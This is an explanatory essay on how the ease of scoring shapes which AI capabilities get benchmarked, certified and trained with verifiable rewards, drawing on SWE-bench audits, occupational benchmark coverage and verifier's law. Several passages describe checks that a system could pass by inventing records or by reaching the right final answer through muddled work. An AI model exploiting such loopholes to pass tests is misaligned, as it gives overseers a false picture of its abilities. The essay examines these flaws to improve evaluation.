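# How measurability shapes which AI capabilities are evaluated and certified

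## Evaluation, certification and what makes a capability measurable

Developers, governments and independent laboratories test artificial intelligence (AI) systems to learn what they can do, and use the results when they train, release, buy or regulate them. Some abilities are far easier to test than others. A computer can check within minutes whether a repaired program runs correctly, but no comparable check exists for whether a system has advised a grieving person well or managed a team competently. This difference may give people a distorted picture of what AI can do. It may also skew how the technology develops, if developers focus on the abilities that are easier to score.

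A capability is something an AI system can do under stated conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes how competently the system does it. The conditions matter because nobody observes a capability directly. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a capability to the fragility of a wine glass, which is fragile even while intact because it would break if struck hard enough. The paper treats what is to be measured as a function, p(v | π, θ), which gives the probability of a behaviour v given the demands of the task (π) and the properties of the system (θ). On this view, a tester measures arithmetic ability by gradually lengthening the numbers and noting where the answers start to go wrong. A percentage score on one set of sums only samples the function.

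An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a system can do or tends to do, such as an exam, a simulated attack, or a month of observation in a clinic. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare one system with another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and breaks each one into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school mathematics word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the right one.

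Certification comes after evaluation and has a different purpose. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Someone must therefore write down the requirements before anything can be certified against them.

### From a research paper to a certificate

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the tests that came with each fix. The AI system receives the report and the code but never sees the tests. Its fix counts only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

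OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaned set of 500 of these tasks. The company made the set one of several evaluations for the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the score had then become standard in announcements of new models, and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Leading models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. It also acknowledged that such results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed ones can affect research priorities.

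A company can also see from a published score where its model lags. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measurement to Meaning* that organisations use benchmarks and similar instruments to allocate resources and guide further training. Where a program does the scoring, the same kind of check can also serve as the training signal, called a "verifiable reward".

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to assess with technical tools that include benchmarks. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which are much easier to count than capabilities are to test. One proposal in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* would apply principal components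 analysis, a statistical technique, to a set of existing benchmarks. This would produce a compact measure of general capability for identifying models that pose systemic risk.

Certification, the last step, is the least settled. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that builds benchmarks, has announced a programme that would openly link practice tests to guide the tuning of a model, an official test, and a "risk label" that buyers without technical training could read. It presents the programme as filling a gap in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that sets requirements for procedures and governance but specifies no empirical metrics for a model to meet. As a benchmark builder, MLCommons has an interest in that diagnosis, but it acknowledges in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, that standards and certification efforts for AI are still relatively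 small in scale and influence. It attributes this to high start-up costs and doubt about whether regulators will recognise the results.

### Five properties of a measurable capability

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while limits on human time and slow feedback keep the cost of verifying the result from falling as well. They call the difference between what AI agents can execute and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap". Their argument is theoretical, but it is consistent with the fact that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

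Cost and delay leave out a good deal, however. A coin toss is a cheap and instant way to grade an essay. A fuller account of measurability needs five properties:

- Agreement: competent judges accept the same results as good.
- Cost: each judgement takes little money or expert time.
- Speed: the verdict arrives soon after the performance.
- Repeatability: the same performance earns the same score on another day, or in another laboratory.
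- Closeness: the score lies near the outcome that people actually care about.

Measurability in this sense depends on both the task and how it is scored, so comparing tasks requires stating the scoring method for each. The grades below are rough judgements.

| | Fixing a software bug | Finding pneumonia on an X-ray | Advising a bereaved person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring method | The project's own tests | Labels from a panel of radiologists | The person's condition months later |
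| Agreement | Fairly good | Fair | Poor |
| Cost | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Speed | Good | Good | Poor |
| Repeatability | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Closeness | Fair | Fair | Good |

The high grades for the software bug come with some reservations. To build the cleaned version of SWE-bench, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three developers assigned to each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid repairs and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and the company dropped 68.3% of the tasks. The procedure was deliberately strict, since one serious objection from one reviewer was enough to remove a task. Still, the choice of tasks greatly affected the score, as GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the cleaned one. Repeatability is also limited, because a test can fail due to the computer running it. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluations, the research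 group uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its own machines. Closeness is limited as well, because a repair that passes every test may still be clumsy code that the project's maintainers would refuse.

The hard part of testing an AI on the X-ray is establishing the correct answer. Pneumonia shows up as a shadow on the lung, but so do fluid, a collapsed section of lung and some tumours. Radiologists who look at the same picture sometimes disagree, so a test builder may ask several of them and take the majority view. The panel is expensive, but it is needed only once, and a computer can then compare a million answers with the stored labels for almost nothing. The scoring is perfectly consistent, which hides the fact that a second panel would have labelled some pictures differently. Matching the labels also doesn't show that patients would recover. A doctor weighs the picture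 together with fever, cough and blood tests, and a correct finding helps only if the right treatment follows.

Advice to a bereaved person is hard to measure by almost every criterion. One widow wants help with the funeral and the bank, another wants to talk about her husband, and experienced counsellors may disagree about what either of them needs. It may take months to see whether the advice helped, and by then family, work and time will also have affected how the person is doing. Evaluators also can't repeat the conversation with the same person in the same week of grief. However, a follow-up does closely measure what the advice was meant to improve, which is how the person is faring.

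### Cheap scores and distant outcomes

A tester who finds that follow-up too slow can instead ask the user to press a button at the end of the chat to say whether it was helpful. Or a second AI model can grade the transcript against a rubric, a list of criteria such as acknowledging the loss, making no medical claims and mentioning a helpline. These methods are cheaper, faster and easier to repeat. They also improve agreement, since any two judges can agree on whether a reply mentions a helpline. But they are less close to what the tester wants to measure, because a reply can meet every criterion and leave the person as lonely as before.

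The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automated grading can create pressure to measure constructs that are "readily machine-scoreable". It advises evaluators to treat automation as an explicit design decision and to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that automated benchmarks are useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money but cannot meet every objective. A rough score today may be more useful to a developer than a good one next year, provided the developer remembers that it is rough.

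### Proxies and construct validity

The helpline criterion is a proxy, a quantity that someone measures in place of the thing they care about. Nearly every score is a proxy. In OpenAI's audit of its cleaned benchmark, one task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. A programmer who solved the problem perfectly but chose another name would have achieved the goal, a working repair, and still failed the tests, which were the proxy.

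Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. It depends on the claim as well as the test. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that correctly answers 15 of 20 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises, which use related techniques. It is much weaker evidence that the system can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert, because reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. Establishing that would require other evidence.

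Many benchmark papers offer no evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues found such evidence in 53.4% of the articles they reviewed. The EU AI Act depends on this evidence, because Recital 111 calls for the benchmarks behind a classification to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. A quality like consolation has to be defined before a benchmark for it can be validated. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform for testing how AI affects people, therefore calls for explicit definitions of each construct and openness about the exact criteria of a test.

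### Coverage gap, proxy failure and displacement

Complaints that AI testing favours the measurable usually run together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A coverage gap is an important capability that has few or no tests. To show one, a researcher needs a list of important capabilities drawn up independently of the available tests, and a count of the tests for each. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did this by using a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks under the capabilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) applies the same approach to office work, with a list drawn from organisation theory, and finds limited and uneven coverage of the organisational conditions in which people do their jobs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, acknowledges as a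 limitation that benchmarks are "far from covering" the range of economically useful tasks, but doesn't base this on a count. Even a careful count shows only that tests are missing. It cannot show that they are missing because the work is hard to score, or that AI systems do the untested work badly.

Proxy failure, often called Goodhart's law, occurs when optimising a proxy weakens its link to the goal. Showing this requires tracking the proxy over time alongside an independent measure closer to the goal, to see whether the two diverge. A test that was poor from the start does not qualify. In OpenAI's audit, reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks, which is a flaw in the original test. That figure is unrepresentative because the company had picked tasks that a strong model often failed. Every leading model tested in the audit could also reproduce the original fix, or exact details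 of the problem statement, for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. This is much closer to proxy failure, although the audit did not track a separate measure of programming skill alongside the score.

Displacement is a loss, or a smaller gain, in an unscored capability because of effort on a scored one. It is hard to prove because a capability can improve every year and still suffer displacement, if it would have improved faster otherwise. The cleanest evidence would come from giving one copy of a model extra training on code, giving a second copy the same amount of training spread more widely, and having people judge the advice each copy gave. Somebody would have to pay for that judging at least once, because nobody normally measures the quality of advice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes roughly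 similar studies, in which training techniques meant to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently degraded others. But researchers had scores for all of those qualities, so the studies demonstrate a trade-off without showing that the losses fall on unscored capabilities.

A coverage gap and proxy failure can both exist without displacement. Suppose nobody tests AI systems on advice to the bereaved, and coding scores have become a poor measure of coding skill. The advice may still be improving as fast as it would have otherwise, because training on other tasks helps or because a developer acts on users' complaints. Displacement can also occur without proxy failure, since engineers could neglect everything else to raise a coding score that is accurate.

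## How the cost of scoring decides which tests are built

Building a benchmark requires choosing a task, collecting examples of it, deciding what counts as a good answer and finding a way to grade the replies. For SWE-bench, open-source programmers had already done most of this, because their bug reports came with fixes and tests. A researcher who wants to test whether an AI system can manage a team would have to do this work themselves. No public archive holds thousands of management problems with their solutions, experienced managers would disagree about many of the solutions, and an expert would have to grade each reply. The researcher can pay for all this or test a related skill that is cheaper to score. The second choice may produce a benchmark with "management" in its title that still leaves the ability to manage a team untested.

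### Choosing a task

In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues that a lack of tests for a capability can discourage people from building them. Reiter works on AI that supports patients, and has repeatedly seen language models produce text that upsets them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seemed to handle emotion better. A journalist suggested to Reiter that people find a capability less interesting if standard benchmarks cannot assess it, and gave this improvement as an example. Reiter calls the logic circular. Few people care about benchmarks for emotional capabilities, so the capabilities seem less important, which further reduces interest in building the benchmarks.

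The only evidence for this loop is one conversation, in which Reiter suspected the journalist of exaggerating, and Reiter's own failure to get support for work on such benchmarks. The loop can also be broken, because users can notice what no benchmark measures. Several users told Reiter that GPT-4.5 did much better in some applications for patients.

Researchers build tests even for concepts that lack an agreed definition. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, and judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Including the papers with no definition, about 59% lacked an agreed one. Yet 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching against a stored answer for at least part of the score, so at least 40% must have used it to measure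 something that had no agreed definition.

Researchers test contested qualities such as harmlessness, but often with questions that a program can mark. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because deciding whether a definition is contested takes judgement. When two reviewers separately coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

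### Finding examples

Test examples cost least when somebody else has already collected them. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their examples only from readily accessible datasets, a practice called convenience sampling, and another 27.0% took some of their examples this way. They also found that 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English.

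Tests that reuse existing examples also inherit choices that the original writers made for other reasons. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its writers pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on those problems would not predict its performance on larger numbers, where language models do worse.

Exams also tend to test what is easy to score, because examiners have to mark thousands of candidates fairly. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) argue in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise, gives too much weight to knowledge of the law and too little to practical skills. They add that practical skills are far harder to measure in a standardised exam on a computer, and that language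 models happen to be good at the part the exam favours. A benchmark that reuses the exam's questions has the same bias.

For some kinds of work, test builders have little existing material to borrow. Before programmers write any code, somebody has to work out what the software should do and list the requirements. Companies treat these documents as confidential and seldom show them to academics, as *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025) explains. Personnel files and records of medical consultations are similarly hard to obtain, and they also raise privacy concerns.

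### Settling the right answer

The next step varies widely even within a single profession such as law. Kapoor and colleagues divide legal tasks into three types and ask, for each type, whether people can identify a correct answer and whether the AI system has the information the answer depends on.

Of three types of legal task, processing information is the easiest to evaluate. If a tool sorts requests for legal help by area of law, lawyers can label the same requests, and everything relevant is in the text. Preparing a court filing is much harder to evaluate because it calls for judgement. Two good lawyers may choose different strategies, so there is no single correct document. The third type is prediction, such as how a court will rule or whether a defendant will reoffend. The outcome eventually becomes known, but the facts that decide it may be missing from the data.

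Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the tasks that could most change the legal profession are also the hardest to evaluate. Software has summarised legal documents for more than a decade, and people without law degrees can do much of this work, so a better tool changes little for experts. Drafting and dispute resolution take much more skilled labour, and automating them would change the profession far more. These tasks also leave the most room for exaggerated claims because they are hard to evaluate.

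This argument is about consequences for lawyers and applies less well to consequences for clients. Translation counts as information processing and is comparatively easy to score, yet Kapoor and colleagues note that a translation error can lead to the rejection of a refugee's asylum application. Some information-processing tasks are also hard to score. In one lawsuit between two metal producers, the parties disagreed about how much text one of them could black out in the documents it handed over, and a judge had to decide.

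Models have improved a great deal since Kapoor and colleagues wrote in February 2024, but that doesn't settle what a good filing looks like. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) still describes human judgement as the most reliable but least scalable way to score open-ended legal work. Automatic comparison with a reference answer works particularly poorly, because a program that counts shared words favours drafts with similar wording, and one that compares meanings picks up the topic more than the argument. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) adds that exam questions and prediction accuracy are insufficient, since a model may reach the right result by reasoning that looks correct and still be unsuitable for use if it doesn't handle cases fairly and safely.

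### Automating the grading

Human graders must be paid again for every new model, while stored answers can be reused. This probably explains much of the preference for automatic scoring. Of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues, 40.7% used only exact matching and 1.8% used only human ratings. Human ratings made up at least part of the score in 13.0% of the benchmarks, and 17.1% used a second language model as a judge.

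Even among automatic tests, researchers tend to choose the cheaper ones. Reiter noticed that many of them reported scores on HumanEval because SWE-bench was complicated and expensive to run. HumanEval is an older set of short programming exercises that anyone can run in minutes, though it is less like a programmer's job than SWE-bench.

Automatic grading can also leave out part of a task that the benchmark nominally includes. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, read the test code for all 25 public "Integration" tasks in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. One task asks the system to upload a list of users to a storage service. Its six tests check, for example, that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded list with the original. In 13 of the 25 tasks, a system could alter the source data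 or invent records and still pass every test. For the user-list task, Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts that passed all six tests, and a single extra check caught all three, so the cost of scoring can't be the whole explanation for the omission.

### Agent benchmarks compared with American jobs

If people build benchmarks where examples, answers and graders already exist, the benchmarks should cluster in a few kinds of work. *AI Agents for Human Work*, a project published in March 2026 by Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, is the most detailed test of this so far. The team collected 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They compared these benchmarks with 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs and the activities each involves.

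The comparison requires a translation because engineers and labour economists describe work in different terms. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of "implement bubble sort", an exercise in sorting a list. In O\*NET's terms, this belongs to the activity of writing and maintaining computer programs and the skill of working with computers. The team had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, match each example to every activity and skill that seemed relevant. To save money, they worked in small batches and stopped when new examples added almost nothing to the range of work covered. They took about 300 examples from most of the large benchmarks and all the examples from the small ones, for a total of just over 10,000.

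Three graduate students then reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model's choice of occupation 92% of the time and its choice of skill 93% of the time. The students came from the team's own institution and saw the model's answers before judging them, which may have raised the agreement. Still, even an error rate several times higher could not produce differences as large as those the team found.

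Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 8,622 examples, by far the most of any group, according to the team's chart in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*. That is 45% of the 19,179 total across all groups, which counts an example more than once if it belongs to several groups. According to the team, these occupations make up 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%.

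A group's representation ratio is its share of the examples divided by its share of jobs, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares match. The team's own employment share for computing gives a ratio of 5.9, but that share seems too high for the whole US workforce. The chart shows 5.2 million computing workers, which fits much better with the 3.4% of jobs given in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*. The table uses the Bureau's shares.

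| Occupational group | Share of benchmark examples | Share of US jobs, May 2024 | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 45% | 3.4% | 13 |
| Office and administrative support | 17% | 11.8% | 1.4 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

The ratios for management, law and engineering are less certain than those for computing and office work, because they use percentages the team stated instead of counts from the chart. For management, the stated percentage is lower than the chart's. The chart has 676 management examples, or 3.5% of the total, which would make the ratio 0.5. If the stated percentages for law and engineering are too low by the same factor, both ratios are close to 1 and neither field is under-represented.

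Counts per worker avoid this problem. The benchmarks contain about 1,660 examples for every million computing workers and about 61 for every million managers, a ratio of 27 to 1. Relative to total pay ($564 billion a year for computing and $1,326 billion for management), the ratio is 30 to 1. The findings of a surplus of examples in computing and a shortage in management are therefore well supported, but the finding of a shortage in law and engineering is not.

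Among skills, "working with computers" had 6,840 examples. "Guiding and motivating subordinates" and "developing teams" had none, and the whole category of interacting with others had very few. To score interpersonal skills, a grader would have to judge their effect on other people, often over months.

The study covers only agent benchmarks, which limits how far its findings apply. It notes that many neglected fields have plenty of simpler tests, in which a model answers one question at a time. Law, for example, has LegalBench, which lawyers and AI researchers built together. In the broader collection that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 5.7% of benchmarks covered code generation, compared with 18.5% for reasoning. The agent-benchmark study also counts examples regardless of how often they are used, so a benchmark that appears in every product launch can count the same as one that developers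 ignore.

### Programmers, useful code and available data

The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford team attributes the imbalance to benchmark builders favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. The occupational data are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if builders tested programming because they are programmers themselves, because code is useful in every field, or because programming data are easy to obtain.

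The figures do rule out two other explanations. Benchmark builders are not following the number of jobs or the money paid for them, since management exceeds computing on both. They are also not leaving out the other fields because the work is physical. The team had a language model classify the tasks in each occupation as digital or physical, and it labeled 88% of management tasks digital, along with 70% in law and 71% in architecture and engineering. Even if the classification is rough, most of this work takes place on a computer, where an AI agent could attempt it.

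The idea that builders test what they know has some support. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that datasets tend to reflect the priorities of the people who create them, and cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks in which the popular ones came mostly from elite Western institutions. Office work has more than its share of examples even though few benchmark builders are clerks, but this is weak evidence against a simple version of the idea, because programmers also fill in forms and send emails.

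A comparison within software engineering is a better test, because nearly all the benchmark builders there are programmers or close to it. *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted 178 benchmarks by stage of development. About 61% dealt with implementation (writing the code), but only 5% with requirements and 3% with design. The builders' profession can't easily explain this, since it is much the same at every stage, though programmers may simply find coding more interesting than interviewing clients. The survey also doesn't report how much of a software engineer's time each stage takes, so its percentages can't be converted into representation ratios like those for occupations.

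There are few benchmarks for requirements, partly because companies guard their requirements documents closely and little data is available. Estimates of the shortage vary. Wang and colleagues list nine benchmarks for requirements, while *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* counts 25 for requirements and analysis. Wang and colleagues also fault two of their nine for relying on subjective human scores, which are hard to reproduce. The criticism is fair, but it gives benchmark builders a reason to choose tasks that a program can grade.

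Researchers in user interface design have large collections of real app screens and have built benchmarks from them. Wang and colleagues found that these benchmarks mostly ask a model to find or describe a screen, and seldom to design one. Finding and describing are easier to score because they have fixed reference answers. The builders had both the data and the expertise, so a lack of either is a poor explanation for why they seldom tested design. Only a handful of benchmarks are involved, but they come closest to separating the effect of the cost of scoring from other explanations.

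The data explanation also overlaps with the explanation based on scoring costs. Courts publish a vast number of decisions, but little legal work comes with an accepted assessment of its quality. Open-source code often does, because projects include their own tests.

Programming may also have so many benchmarks because code is useful. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* describes software engineering as an incubator for applying agents to other kinds of work, with broader benchmarks expected to follow. Current use fits this view well. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's public interface, close to computing's 45% share of the benchmark examples. Compared with current use, then, the benchmarks hardly look skewed. But customers use agents for the work that agents do well, and agents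 may do well at programming partly because developers had so many tests to improve them on. The occupational data describe a single moment, so they cannot show which came first. Finding out would require tracing, in each field, whether heavy use of agents came before or after the benchmarks.

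## How measurable tasks become training targets

Developers can use software tests to train an AI system as well as to measure it. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, which pushes it towards imitating them. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When an automatic check such as a software test supplies the score, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

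### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has to add up all the multiples of 7 between 1 and 100, and the training program stores the answer, 735. The model writes eight solutions, with some randomness in its choice of words so that they differ. The program reads the last number in each solution and gives 1 point for 735 and 0 for anything else. Two of the eight solutions pass, so the average score is 0.25.

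The program then subtracts the average from each score, which leaves the two correct solutions at +0.75 and the six wrong ones at −0.25. It makes the words of the correct solutions more likely and the words of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. A popular version of the method, group relative policy optimization, also divides by the standard deviation of the scores (0.43 here), giving +1.73 and −0.58. After many rounds, more of the model's solutions pass. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. But the check covers only the final number, so a muddled solution that ends in 735 gets the same score as a sound one.

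*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula. Over many problems, training maximises

E[verify(y, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is the model's answer and a is the reference answer. The function "verify" equals 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't, so the first term is the average pass rate. The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, for letting the model π drift too far from its starting version π₀.

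If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is about 10% if the model solves the problem a quarter of the time, but 92% if it solves it once in a hundred tries. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a very hard problem until it can sometimes solve it. Developers can begin with easier problems, or have the model imitate worked solutions first. The Chinese company DeepSeek used worked solutions this way for its R1 model, according to *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner.

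The method also fails if there is nothing to put in the place of "verify", as with advice to a bereaved person. People could score each attempt, but then, as Toner points out, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders to read. Even small training runs need many attempts. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which a model produced about 61,000 answers to mathematics problems, and the whole run took 2.6 hours on one machine. Grading those answers at five minutes each would take one person more than two years of full-time work. If the score depended on how the bereaved person was doing months later, the developer would also have to wait months between rounds.

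Developers use a reward model as a partial substitute. This is a second AI model trained on many human comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer. It can score any reply instantly, but the score only predicts human opinion, and nobody has checked that the reply is right or that it helped.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei has turned this dependence on checking into a general prediction. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in and moments to verify. With diets it is the other way round, since anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this is good for people. According to verifier's law, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve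 every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a developer can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the check tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

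The first four overlap heavily with agreement, speed, cost and closeness, the properties that make a capability measurable in general. Continuous reward matters mainly for training. If eight programs all fail, but one passes seven of its ten tests and another passes two, the model can still learn from the difference.

The law is hard to refute as worded. If AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can reply that the task is impossible or that AI will solve it later. Wei gives a rough deadline, predicting that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties in the next few years. One good counterexample would be a task that people can already do and a computer can check, but that AI still cannot do after years of well-funded training. The proportionality claim would also be weakened if AI improved just as fast on tasks that are hard to check.

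Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The evidence therefore includes hardly any tasks that are difficult to verify, which makes it hard to tell whether AI solved the others because they were easy to verify.

The history of language models only partly fits the law. By imitating text, models learned to write fluent letters and stories, which are hard to grade, while they still made mistakes multiplying large numbers, which any calculator can check. Plenty of human examples can evidently make up for the lack of a check. But Toner argues that imitation tends towards human-level performance, whereas training against an automatic check can go well beyond it, as it did in the board game Go. The law is therefore more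 convincing as a claim about reinforcement learning and superhuman performance than about AI in general.

A task can also become harder to verify as models improve. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper, argues that writing a complex program is no longer difficult for coding agents and that reliably checking it is now the harder problem. In its experiments, carefully designed checks still improved the agents considerably, but the paper concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model gets stronger. Developers have to keep rebuilding the check, so even programming may not stay easy to verify.

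### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical proof is an extreme case in the law's favour, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and that it proves the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof took up 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked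 mathematics. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), who maintain the language and its library of proofs, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* the next day, sooner than any human referee could have read it.

These results match the law's prediction for an easily checked task, but they don't show how much of the success came from verifiable rewards. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The results also provide no evidence about tasks without a checker.

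Even within mathematics, a checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made this point in July 2026 on the 80,000 Hours podcast *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He imagined a machine that could prove or disprove any statement in a microsecond. If it worked through mathematical statements one by one, the stars would burn out before it reached one that mathematicians currently care about. Someone has to pick the questions, and sometimes invent a whole field to ask them in, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Ord thought AI might learn to do this but saw no sign of it yet. In the two cases from autumn 2026, mathematicians had picked the questions long before.

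### Where else computers can grade answers

How much verifier's law matters outside mathematics and programming depends on where else computers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how far progress on automatically graded tasks will spill over into other work. Toner posed both questions in 2025.

A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. Toner's example is whether a particular chemical reaction will produce a certain substance, which takes a laboratory to find out. A poem, by contrast, has no single correct version. A program can still easily check whether it has the requested length or avoids certain words, but a poem can pass these checks without being good.

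Developers can extend training to more areas by having a language model grade the answers, perhaps with a rubric, or by asking users to mark whether an agent did what they wanted. Toner warns that a model's grades aren't guaranteed to match what the developer cares about, such as a working chemical synthesis or a sound legal analysis. A model may still be able to judge work that it couldn't produce, just as a manager can often judge an employee's work. How well this works has to be tested in each area.

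Toner's best guess was that automatic grading would spread to some new areas, but only to a small proportion of what people want from AI. Spillover would then be strong enough to let developers train models in many other areas with only hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples. Toner was unsure how broad each area could be. One set of examples might be enough for a whole personal assistant, or booking flights and scheduling meetings might each need their own.

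A product's success seldom shows how its model acquired a skill. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, received strong reviews for work outside mathematics and programming. Toner could not tell whether OpenAI had found a way to grade web research automatically or whether earlier training on mathematics and code had made the skill easy to learn. Researchers need to control what a model trains on to separate these explanations.

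### Transfer from mathematics and code

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning, which for most of them involved mathematics or code. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points on benchmarks in the areas the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points on other benchmarks. The models varied widely, however. One coding model gained 30 points in its own area and lost 23 elsewhere, while one mathematics model improved in both.

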